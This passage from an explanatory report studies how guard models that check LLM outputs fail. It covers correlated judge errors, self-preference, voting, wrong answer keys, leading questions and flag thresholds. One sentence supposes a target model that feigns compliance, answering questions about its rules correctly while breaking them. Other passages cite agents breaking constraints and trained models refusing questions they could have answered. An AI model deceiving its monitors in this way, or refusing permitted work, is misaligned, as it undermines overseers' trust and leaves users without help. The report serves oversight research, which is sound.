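Kruthof argues that giving way to the latest message can't be the whole explanation, because models that received identical messages had very different failure rates. That argument is weak, since some models may give way more easily than others. The failures in single proposals are better evidence, because there was no later message in those cases.

Lee and colleagues tested this more directly. When an agent stopped early, the software sent it an automatic message telling it to continue. Half of the extra violations under pressure happened before any such message. Sending a message that was only labeled as automatic, with no instruction to continue, made no significant difference in 23 of 24 comparisons. This suggests that the content of the instructions matters more than how recent they are.

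None of these experiments varies workload, conflict and timing separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes. The causes may also differ between models. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It (2026)* describes two models whose internal states showed with 94.5% and 88.0% accuracy whether an unstated constraint applied, though their answers often ignored it. Copying in activations from a prompt that stated the constraint pushed Qwen3-14B strongly towards the right answer but did not help GPT-OSS-20B.

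### Questions that might predict compliance better

A question can help a guard only if targets that will break a rule answer it differently from targets that will follow it. Easy application questions can fail to separate the two, as restatement can. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir et al., 2026) asked 14 models to name the winner of a football shootout under altered rules, such as a point for each miss. The two reasoning models answered every question correctly when the prompt contained no worked examples. Gemma 2 27B got only 48% right when misses earned points, so the same questions could reveal a problem in a weaker model. The paper didn't test whether these answers predict how well a model follows rules in its own work.

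Three kinds of question seem more promising than restatement. For the measles study, a guard could ask:

| Kind of question | Example | Failure it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New case | May the study include a county with 4,000 residents? | Misunderstanding the rule |
| Conflict | If the user asks for an addition that breaks a constraint, what should you do? | Putting the request above the rule |
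| Current draft | What is the smallest county your proposal includes? | Drifting from the rule while writing |

The question about the draft seems best suited to the failures in DriftBench. An accurate answer would have been 1,000 residents, which a program could have compared with the 10,000 in the brief. This checks the output more than comprehension, but the target model only has to report a number rather than judge its own work. The conflict question better suits the failures of office agents, though a model could answer it correctly and still finish the forbidden task.

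There is little evidence that any of these would work. The potemkin study comes closest to testing new cases, and its extra questions helped only modestly. Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice test of whether a model had identified the task was barely better than chance at predicting wrong answers, though most of those errors probably came from missing knowledge. Neither study tested whether a model's answers predict which of its outputs will break an instruction.

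DriftBench would make that test fairly easy, because Kruthof released the briefs and full transcripts. Researchers could ask the same models the new questions in copies of those conversations, then compare the answers with human labels of the final proposals.

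## When the guard model is the source of the error

A guard can follow every step of a check and still reach the wrong verdict. It may share the target's misreading, mark replies against a wrong answer key, check something other than what the user asked for, or reveal the answer in its questions. The instructions may also allow two readings, so no single answer key is right. The guard's records look normal in all these cases, so someone has to look for the error.

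### When the guard shares the target's misreading

If the guard interprets "the parties" as the two signatories, as the target does in the contract example, it will pass a summary that names the companies. A second guard helps only if it tends to miss different failures from the first.

The share of bad outputs that two guards both miss is:

both miss = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the guards' miss rates, and r is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each guard misses 20% of bad outputs. If their misses are independent, r is 0 and they jointly miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If r is 0.5, they jointly miss 12% (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16), three times as many.

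A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for strong models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

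Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had LLM judges choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation between the errors of leading commercial models and those of small open ones was only 0.07.

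A weaker model can therefore make a better second guard than another strong one. If two strong guards each miss 20% of bad outputs, with a correlation of 0.56 between their misses, both will miss 13% of them. If the second guard is instead a small model that misses 40%, but the correlation is only 0.07, both will miss about 9%. The small model would probably also raise more false alarms, so this makes most sense where a missed failure does far more harm than an unnecessary review.

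Pairs of models vary widely around the average in how often they make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares repeated answers from four pairs of models to difficult science questions. In comparisons where at least one model was wrong, one pair gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time and another pair 2.1%. A builder couldn't have known which pair to use from the company names alone.

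Two guards that share a misreading will miss the same failures more often than chance predicts. To check for this, a builder can run both guards on 50 outputs that people have confirmed as bad. If each guard misses 10 and their errors are independent, they should share about two misses. Six shared misses would mean a correlation of 0.5, and the builder should try a different second guard. The test should use real instructions, because these studies measured errors on questions and on comparisons of responses, not misread instructions.

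### Judges that favour models like themselves

Shared errors also make a judge lenient towards models that resemble it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark, without an answer key, 39 models' answers to 8,707 hard questions. They measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answers, after allowing for their accuracy. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks.

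Some of that correlation arises because better models are both more similar to strong judges and more often correct. Controlling for accuracy still left correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

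Kim and colleagues point out that a judge model will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. This can happen even if the model has no preference for familiar writing.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether clear rules prevent the problem. Twelve models wrote responses and then judged whether their own and other models' responses met single requirements. A program had already worked out the right verdicts. The researchers measured:

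self-preference = share of its own failures a judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures it passes

A value of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges scored above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Qwen3-235B showed the larger of those two effects, passing its own failures 30% more often than those of unrelated models.

The effect was much stronger for code, where the judges had to decide whether a program would pass a given test. GPT-5's score was 20, meaning it approved its own failing programs 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. Since it can't have approved more than 100% of its own failures, it must have approved at most 5% of the unrelated models' failures. This is probably because a model that misunderstands a problem while writing a program misunderstands it again while judging the program.

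More reasoning did not reduce self-preference on IFEval. Judging one requirement at a time, which makes judges more accurate, slightly increased it. A majority vote among five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

A builder can test whether a guard is biased toward the target model's outputs by comparing the share of known failures it passes from the target with the share it passes from unrelated models. Instructions that set word limits or forbid certain words are useful for this test because a program can easily label thousands of failures. If the guard passes a clearly larger share of the target's failures, the builder should replace it with a model from another family and test the new guard the same way.

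### Why more votes add so little

Asking many judges to vote seems a natural answer to errors by a single guard. A simple formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority label from 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

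The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two related tests, the best member beat the panel. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. Standard ways of combining the votes, such as weighting them by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

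Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were still worth only about two votes on the same kind of task. Starting with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges, they replaced at most two members that duplicated others. The replacements were less accurate individually, but their measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25% to 56%, and the panel's accuracy rose slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

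#### Voting and trying again

Voting is more useful when the target can try again. Watts and Sokol (2026) tested this in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, using a maths problem that GPT-4o-mini could nearly always solve. After the model answered, a scripted user insisted on a plausible wrong answer, and the model then gave a wrong final answer in 62 of 100 trials.

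The researchers then had six copies of the same model check each final answer. If fewer than four approved it, the system generated a new one. The system needed 2,405 attempts to accept 1,000 answers, of which 15.6% were wrong. Each accepted answer cost 6.61 times as much as an unchecked one.

The system appears to have accepted answers with three approvals rather than four. In an earlier sample, checkers approved 73% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones. Putting those rates into the paper's formula gives a failure rate of about 15% with a threshold of three, close to the paper's prediction of 15.5%, and about 4% with a threshold of four. The system also accepted 42% of attempts, which fits a threshold of three much better than four. Requiring four approvals might therefore have done considerably better, at a higher cost.

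More checkers should reduce failures further, but as voting removes the obvious errors, convincing ones make up more of what remains. Watts and Sokol estimated that cutting failures tenfold would add 3.84 times the cost of an unchecked answer if all wrong answers were equally convincing, and 9.91 times if some were more convincing than others.

Voting can push failures towards zero only if at least one good answer wins more approval than every bad one. A shared misreading breaks this condition. If every checker thinks "the parties" means the signatories, a bad summary that names the companies can win as many votes as a good one, and another attempt won't help. This problem shows up when a known bad output keeps winning nearly unanimous approval. The remedy is to replace the vote on that requirement with a program, a person or a guard that has caught this kind of error before.

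### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose the guard misreads "the parties" when it writes its answer key, and records "yes" as the right answer to "May the summary name the two companies?" The guard will then wrongly pass a target that made the same mistake and wrongly flag one that understood the instruction.

The clearest sign of a faulty answer key is that many different models give the same "wrong" answer to a question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looks at how 37 models answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of those cases, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

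Agreement between a few models is much weaker evidence, because Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistake. The same 37 models all failed 160 questions, and the answer key was right in most of those cases. If every model disagrees with the key, that is a reason for a person to check the question, but not a reason to change the key automatically.

A guard can catch some wrong answer keys before using them. A second model, preferably one that tends to make different mistakes from the guard, can answer each question from the original instructions without seeing the key. If its answer differs from the key, the guard can drop the question or show it to the user. When the same instructions will apply to hundreds of contracts, it is worth having a person approve five questions and answers once.

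### When a sound guard checks the wrong thing

A guard may apply its rules perfectly to the wrong material. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, describes a system in which a language model splits a maths problem into parts, solves them and combines the results, while a separate program checks the work. The program got all 42 of its own test cases right, but the system still let errors through in three ways:

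| What went wrong | The same error with the contract | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model split the problem wrongly, so the program checked the wrong parts | The target lists the rules and leaves out the ban on names, and the guard checks that list | Take the rules from the user's own message |
| The program checked the parts but never saw the final answer | The guard approves a draft, and the target then adds a company's name | Check the exact text the user will receive |
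| The model being tested stated the condition to check | The target says the ban covers the signatories, and the guard searches only for their names | Have the guard interpret the original wording |

In one run, the final answer to a problem was the range from −1 to 1 instead of the correct range, 0 to 1. Checking the separate parts could not reveal the error, but checking the final answer did.

A guard can also miss an error because it has no check for it. One maths problem had two solutions, 0 and 2, and the model gave only 2. The checking program put 2 into the equation, confirmed that it worked, and passed the answer. It found the omission only when it solved the equation itself and compared the solutions. Similarly, a summary can break a rule and still pass every check on a guard's list if the list is missing that rule. To prevent this, the guard can look for at least one check for each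 sentence of the instructions and report any sentence that has none.

Yin's system was less accurate than the language model alone. It solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the model solved all 20 each time. The problems were too easy to leave room for improvement, and Yin attributes most of the variation to how the model split them. Yin wrote the test cases and used only one family of models, so the tests show that these errors happen but not how often.

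Sometimes the guard isn't running at all. Yin also tested NeMo Guardrails, an open-source guard system from Nvidia. With the fact check on, it caught contradictory facts in all 30 trials. But a user could set the fact-checking option without enabling the check itself, and the system gave no warning. Contradictory facts then passed in all 30 trials.

A guard that rarely raises a flag may have an excellent target, or it may be checking the wrong text. The simplest way to find out is to plant an error, such as inserting a company's name into the final summary or removing a rule from the target's list, and see whether the guard flags it. It makes sense to repeat this test after every change to the system, because the guard's own test cases can't detect a broken connection between the guard and the rest of the system.

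### Questions that give away the answer

If the guard model asks "May the summary name the two companies?", the question suggests that naming them might be a problem. A target model that had overlooked the instruction not to name them could infer this from the question and correctly answer no, even though it might have named both companies if it had not been asked.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found a similar gap between what models notice when asked and what they do by default. They gave ten models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous. But when given the questions to answer, the models almost always answered, and none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The experiment didn't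 test comprehension questions, but it shows that models can recognise a problem when asked about it directly, yet not act on it in their ordinary work.

A guard can measure how strongly a question hints at the expected answer by asking it in a copy of the conversation with the rule deleted. Without the ban on names, the right answer to the question about the companies is yes. If the target still says no, it is responding to the question rather than the instructions, so a no in the real conversation is weak evidence that it noticed the ban.

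The guard can use questions about rules that don't exist, such as "May the summary give the year of the contract?", for the same purpose. No rule forbids giving the year, so a target that answers no may be treating every question as a warning. Another remedy is to show the target several possible openings for the summary and ask which it would use, without pointing out that only some of them name a company.

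Better questions solve only part of the problem, because a target model with a reason to appear compliant may correctly answer questions about its instructions and then not follow those instructions.

### Instructions with more than one reading

When instructions have two reasonable readings, an answer key that accepts only one is unfair. The target model may follow the reading that the user didn't intend, and the guard model will report a misreading. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) describes the opposite mistake, in which people blame faulty reasoning for an error that began with an ambiguous prompt.

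The guard can separate these cases by working out the possible readings before it looks at the target's output:

1. A model lists the ways to interpret the instruction.
2. It merges versions that mean the same thing.
3. It discards any reading that the rest of the user's material rules out.
4. The guard compares the target's reading with those that remain.

| Readings that remain | Target's reading | Verdict |
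|---|---|---|
| One | The same | Understood |
| One | A different one | Misreading |
| Several | One of them | Legitimate second reading |
| Several | None of them | Misreading |

If the contract defines "the parties" as the two companies at the start, the term can't mean the signatories, and the target has misread the instruction. In the earlier pagination example, numbered pages and an endless scroll might both be plausible readings. But if the rest of the website uses numbered pages, the guard can reasonably rule out the endless scroll.

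Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, tested the first two steps as a way to detect ambiguity. A model generated clarifications of a question and grouped those with the same meaning. The researchers then measured how widely the groups were spread. For "When did the series *The Office* end?", one group would concern the American series and another the British one.

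They argue against judging ambiguity from the answers, as a consistency check would, because two readings can lead to the same answer. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. Rewording a question can also change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same.

When only the clarifications were used, average AUROC across three sets of questions rose from 0.61 to 0.63, and the best versions used between a quarter and a twenty-sixth of the output tokens. This is still a weak detector. The models in Su and Cardie's study also labeled many clear questions as ambiguous. A guard should therefore treat an instruction as ambiguous only if it can identify two readings that would lead to different outputs.

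#### When to ask the user

If two readings remain, the user can settle the matter, but a question costs time. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, propose asking only when the expected benefit of the answer exceeds its cost. For a simple case in which the answer removes all doubt, the rule is:

ask if chance of choosing the wrong reading × cost of that mistake > cost of asking

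Suppose there is a 25% chance that the user meant the other reading, and answering a clarifying question would take the user one minute. If the user will see the summary and can correct it in two minutes, going ahead wastes half a minute on average, so the target should go ahead. If an agent will email the summary to a customer and the mistake would take an hour to repair, going ahead wastes 15 minutes on average, so the target should ask.

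Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their full method on planning household tasks. It satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than always asking for clarification. On ambiguous factual questions, asking for clarification often had no advantage when the user could easily correct the answer afterwards. Language models played the users in both tests, and real users may be less patient or less clear.

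A guard can't rely on the target model to decide when to ask for clarification. Ordinary reasoning models in the same study asked less often when they reasoned for longer. Training can help. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering in 84% of all cases.

Agents also tend to ask about the wrong things. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the goal, context or constraints of 48 computer tasks ambiguous or missing, then ran 20 combinations of models and agent software. Unclear goals reduced the share of tasks completed by 57 percentage points. Unclear constraints reduced it by 2 points but lowered compliance by 73 points.

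The drop in compliance is partly an effect of the scoring, which checked agents against the full set of constraints, including any they had not been told about. But a broken constraint does the user the same damage whether or not the agent knew about it.

Huang and colleagues also estimated that if every agent that asked for clarification had received complete instructions, the agents would have finished many more tasks but still broken most of the same constraints. The agents seem to ask when they can't continue, and an unclear rule seldom stops them. The guard should therefore raise unclear permissions and prohibitions itself, before the agent takes any action that depends on them.

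When a question isn't worth interrupting the user for, the target can state its assumption in the answer. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris, meaning the drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas. The model gives the flight time between the two European cities. If it also states which cities and means of transport it assumed, the user can see the mistake and correct the request. Likewise, the target could add a note under the contract summary that the summary leaves out the signatories' names but keeps the companies' names. That is enough if the user reads the note before sharing the summary.

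## Measuring a guard and deciding what to do with a flag

A guard that scored well in a published test may do badly on a particular company's contracts. Its builder has to test it on the kind of output it will check, work out how reliable its flags are, and decide what should happen after each one.

### Building a test set

1. Collect real requests and the target's outputs.
2. Have people label each output as sound or unreliable, and record separately whether a misreading caused the failure.
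3. Divide the requests into three groups: one for designing the guard's questions, one for choosing its threshold and one for the final test.
4. Run the finished guard on the final group, alongside some cheap alternatives.
5. Report the results for each type of error, with a range that allows for chance.

All the outputs from one request should go into the same group. Otherwise the builder may tune the guard on one summary and test it on a near copy.

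Labelling the cause is the hardest step because one output can contain several interacting errors, some of which follow from an earlier mistake. *OptArgus* (2026) makes this point about mathematical models written by language models. A target that misreads "the parties", for example, might write out both companies' full names and so exceed the word limit. Annotators can label the earliest error, and mark the cause as unclear when nothing reveals it. They can also rerun the request with "the parties" changed to "the two companies". If the error disappears, a misreading is the likely cause. Annotators shouldn't rely on the guard's own comprehension questions, because the labels would then agree with the guard automatically.

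A few wrong labels can distort the result. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review hardware designs written as code. The original collection held 120 pairs, each with a correct and a faulty version. In six pairs, the version labeled faulty worked and had failed only because of a simulator quirk. Those six pairs accounted for half of the faults the models seemed to miss. People should recheck the cases where the guard and the label disagree, and also some where they agree, because correcting only the disagreements can raise the guard's score but never lower it.

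Labels from a single run of an LLM judge may be unreliable. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of the official graders for several tests of agents, in which one model judge changed its verdict on identical input for 72 of 500 tasks.

### Why planted errors flatter a guard

Real misreadings may be rare, so one way to test a guard is to plant some. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) plants factual errors because natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label. Planted errors are already labeled, but they can be easier to detect than natural ones.

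Mahmud tested this on 42 designs that had both a real fault, written by a language model, and a planted one. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). They wrongly rejected the correct designs about equally often in both tests. Mahmud suggests that a planted fault often changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that a model generated to look right.

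*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Detectors trained on labelled examples had an F1 score of 99.6% on a collection in which a model had made up errors on request, but only 66% to 69% on collections of natural errors. The collections also differ in other ways, such as the length of the source texts, so the difference between requested and natural errors may not explain the whole gap.

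Planted errors can still be useful for training. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector that was trained only on errors planted in peer reviews and then found all 20 real errors in a set of 1,161 reviews, but its false alarm rate was 22.1%. If each error was in a different review, the detector raised about 252 false alarms, and only about 7% of its flags were correct.

In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) describe a middle course, collecting real model errors under conditions that make them more likely. A guard's builder could choose instructions with terms that the target often misreads. Testing on these instructions would show how well the guard detects misreadings, but the builder would need a random sample of ordinary requests to estimate how often misreadings occur in normal use.

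### Baselines and chance

A guard should beat three simple alternatives: flagging the same share of outputs at random, using the target model's own confidence, and asking one LLM judge whether the output follows the instructions. Chen and colleagues found that a plain judge was competitive with specialised detectors. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that, in machine translation, a model's confidence often detects made-up text as well as more complex measures do.

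The test of confidence needs realistic source material. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) gave three open models passages rewritten to contain plausible falsehoods. The models often answered wrongly with little sign of uncertainty, even on questions they had usually got right without a passage.

When two guards check the same outputs, only the outputs on which they differ help to show which is better. Suppose guard A catches 12 misreadings that guard B misses, and B catches 4 that A misses. If the guards were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, so the builder shouldn't be too confident in A. (These numbers are invented.)

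The results also go out of date. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models that check whether citations are genuine. Rewording the prompt alone moved a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Between May and September, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 7% to 15% on the same test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training, found that a checker's errors also shift as the model it checks improves. Builders should therefore repeat the final test on fresh outputs whenever the target, the guard or the guard's prompt changes.

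### How many flags are right

In a made-up example, a target produces 1,000 outputs, and 50 of them contain a misreading. The guard catches 80% of the misreadings and flags 10% of the other outputs.

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No misreading | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, a precision of about 30%. The general formula is:

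precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of outputs with a misreading, d is the detection rate, and f is the false alarm rate. The same guard would have a precision of 89% on a test set where half the outputs contain a misreading, so the builder has to use the value of b from ordinary work.

The detection rate is also uncertain. Catching 40 of 50 misreadings gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 66% to 90% for the true rate.

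Labelling fewer outputs makes the estimate much rougher. Suppose people label all 135 flagged outputs but only 173 of the 865 that passed, and find two misreadings among those 173. The best estimate is ten misses in all, but there could be as many as about 36, which would lower the detection rate to 53%.

Kim and colleagues show how severe the problem is when errors are rare. They estimate that about 2% of citations in real submissions to a conference might be fake. The table gives results for three models, with the precision the formula predicts at that rate.

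| Model | Fake citations caught | Valid citations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |

Gemini has the best precision but misses half the fake citations. Sonnet would suit a conference with enough reviewers to check ten flags for every fake they find. DeepSeek catches no more fakes than Sonnet and raises four times as many false alarms.

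### How many bad outputs the guard catches

The user cares about all bad outputs, whatever caused them. In a second invented example, misreading causes 30% of bad outputs. The guard flags 80% of those and 10% of the other bad outputs. Of every 100 bad outputs, it catches 24 of the 30 caused by misreading and 7 of the other 70, or 31 in total.

share caught = m × d + (1 − m) × f

Here m is the share of bad outputs that misreading causes, and f is how often the guard flags bad outputs with other causes. Even a guard that caught every misreading would catch only 37% of the bad outputs. In the mathematics study by Yoshida and colleagues, at most 19% of the wrong answers ignored, invented or misinterpreted conditions, so a guard with the same two rates would catch about 23% of the wrong answers.

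If 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and the guard flags 31 of those along with 10% of the sound ones, 879 outputs will pass and 69 of them will be bad. A pass therefore lowers the chance that an output is bad only from 10% to 7.8%.

The seven extra catches are due to chance, because the guard flags those outputs no more often than it flags sound ones. A test should also record the reasons the guard gives. In Mahmud's study, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. A flag with the wrong reason may still make someone look again, but it could send them to the wrong part of the output.

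### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the chance that an output is bad, and a flag always leads to a correction, it makes sense to flag the output when:

p × cost of a false pass > cost of the delay + (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Solving for p gives:

p > (delay + false alarm) / (false pass + false alarm)

Suppose a bad summary that gets through takes 60 minutes to fix, every flag causes a three-minute delay, and a false alarm wastes another two minutes on needless changes. The threshold is then 5/62, or about 8%. If fixing a bad summary takes only six minutes, the threshold rises to 5/8, or about 63%.

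The next table applies these invented costs to the 1,000 outputs with 50 misreadings. The low threshold is the guard from the first example. The high threshold catches half the misreadings and flags 2% of the other outputs.

| Policy | Misreadings passed | False alarms | Total cost if a false pass costs 60 minutes | Total cost if it costs 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 50 | 0 | 3,000 | 300 |
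| Low threshold | 10 | 95 | 1,195 | 655 |
| High threshold | 25 | 19 | 1,670 | 320 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 950 | 4,900 | 4,900 |

When mistakes are easy to fix, the best policy is to use no guard. A builder can make this table from labelled outputs without knowing p for each one. Using the formula directly requires a *calibrated* score, which means, for example, that about 20% of the outputs with a risk score of 0.2 are bad.

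#### A third choice

A flag can also trigger a better but more expensive check. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, show that, with a calibrated score, the best policy has two thresholds. In terms of risk, the rule is:

- accept the output if p × cost of a false pass < cost of the strong check;
- discard it if (1 − p) × cost of losing a sound output < cost of the strong check;
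- otherwise, run the strong check.

If the strong check is a person who takes three minutes, and replacing a sound summary takes ten, the guard should accept outputs with a risk below 5% and discard those above 70%. If accepting and discarding both have a lower expected loss than the strong check, the guard should choose the option with the lower loss. A guard that gives every output the average risk is calibrated, but its score is useless for this decision because it doesn't identify which outputs need the strong check.

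Kiyani and colleagues also send a small random share of the accepted and discarded outputs to the strong check. Otherwise, a guard that started accepting bad outputs would never get the evidence needed to correct its threshold. Their method adjusts both thresholds after each strong check and keeps the two error rates near chosen targets, even if the requests change over time. The guarantee covers the average over all requests, so the guard could still do badly on one kind of contract.

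### Which check to run first

Checks that use little compute should usually run first, but the best order depends on how many cases each check settles per unit of compute. Suppose one check uses 1 unit and rejects 10% of outputs, while another uses 10 units and rejects 30%. If their verdicts are independent, running the 1-unit check first uses an average of 10 units per output (1 + 0.9 × 10), while the reverse order uses 10.7 (10 + 0.7 × 1).

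For the contract summary, a program can count the words, then a judge can check the notice period and whether the language is plain. Comprehension questions are most useful before the target writes anything, or afterwards to find out why a check failed. Resampling can come last because it requires generating several more summaries. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes similar systems that try models in order of cost and stop once an answer scores high enough.

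Like a second guard, the next check should make different mistakes from the earlier checks. *VStress* (2026) chooses the next check by how much it adds to the evidence so far.

A rule that flags an output when any one signal indicates a problem is cautious, but every extra signal adds false alarms. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) uses such a rule, sending a diagnosis for review if the model's confidence is low, the symptoms don't support the diagnosis, or the language of the notes makes an error more likely.

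Kim and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4.6 look up every citation raised its false alarm rate from 13% to 43%. The rate rose because the model tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no record of it, and real papers are often missing from one database.

Results were much better when a program looked up each citation first and sent only the uncertain cases to Sonnet. This caught 99% of the fake citations and flagged under 4% of the valid ones. The researchers had developed the program alongside the test, so they treat these figures as an upper limit on performance.

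### What to do after a flag

The best response depends on why the check failed.

| What the guard found | Response |
|---|---|
| The target can apply the rule, but the output breaks it | Name the broken rule, try again and check the new output |
| The target misreads a clear rule | Reword the rule and start a new conversation |
| The rule has two reasonable readings | Ask the user, or state the assumption if a mistake would be cheap |
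| The same rule fails again | Use a stronger model or a person |
| The next action is hard to undo | Stop the agent and ask a person |

No study seems to compare these responses on misread instructions. The evidence on reminders is mixed, as Kruthof's test showed. Starting a new conversation removes the faulty draft, which the target might otherwise copy.

Retries need a limit. Suppose the target always misreads a rule and the guard misses 20% of the resulting errors, independently each time. If the system retries until an output passes, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of accepting a bad output within five attempts. Two failures on the same rule are a good reason to change the instruction or bring in a person.

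The system can also decline to answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of when models should decline, lists three reasons to do so: the request has no clear answer, the model isn't confident enough, or answering would conflict with human values. The survey also reports that training models to decline can make them refuse questions they could have answered. Such a refusal is as bad for the user as any other false alarm, so the same calculation should include it.

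Evaluating a guard that may leave cases undecided requires both the share of cases it decides and the error rate among those it accepts. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that once the other cases go to someone else, the output of the whole system is what matters. In the first invented example, the guard passes 865 outputs, of which ten (1.2%) contain misreadings. If a person then corrects 36 of the 40 flagged misreadings, 14 remain among the 1,000 outputs. If the person is tired of false alarms and corrects only half, 30 remain.

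### Systems that act on a guard's verdict

Several experiments have tested systems that decide when to use more resources by first running a check that needs few. They measure whether answers are correct, and none uses comprehension questions as the check, so they show what a builder can achieve with a good risk score but not whether comprehension questions can provide one.

Kiyani and colleagues tested their two-threshold method on small Sudoku puzzles, where one wrong digit can ruin the whole solution. The strong check showed whether each proposed digit was right.

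| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Two thresholds, 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Two thresholds, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With 1% error targets, the method used 46% fewer strong checks than checking every digit and solved almost as many puzzles. The reduction was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weaker check was less decisive. On those problems, the method reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks.

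*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends this method to choose between two small models as checkers. The system learns from past results which one to use, and also takes into account how many of the target's other answers agree. On mathematics problems, it reached 73.3% accuracy at 31% of the cost of a strong check on every answer. Using only one small model gave 67.8% accuracy at 37% of that cost with one model, and 69.8% at 34% with the other.

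The system also accepted only 16% of wrong answers, compared with 77% and 58% for the single checkers, but it rejected 19% of right answers, up from about 8%. Choosing between checkers may account for only part of the gain. The small models gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83 to 0.84 out of 1, so agreement between answers probably helped a lot, but the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

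*Belief-Guided Inference Control for Large Language Model Services via Verifiable Observations* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the verdict to decide when to replace a small model's answer with a larger model's. The system combines checks such as format and consistency into a running estimate of reliability, then uses a limited budget where the risk seems highest. With two Llama models, it scored 92.4% on school word problems. Under the same budget, replacing randomly chosen answers scored 88.9%, a simple confidence threshold 90.4%, and a trained risk predictor 91.2%. Simpler methods therefore achieved most of the gain over random choice, and they avoid the extra training that Yuan and colleagues list as a drawback of their system.
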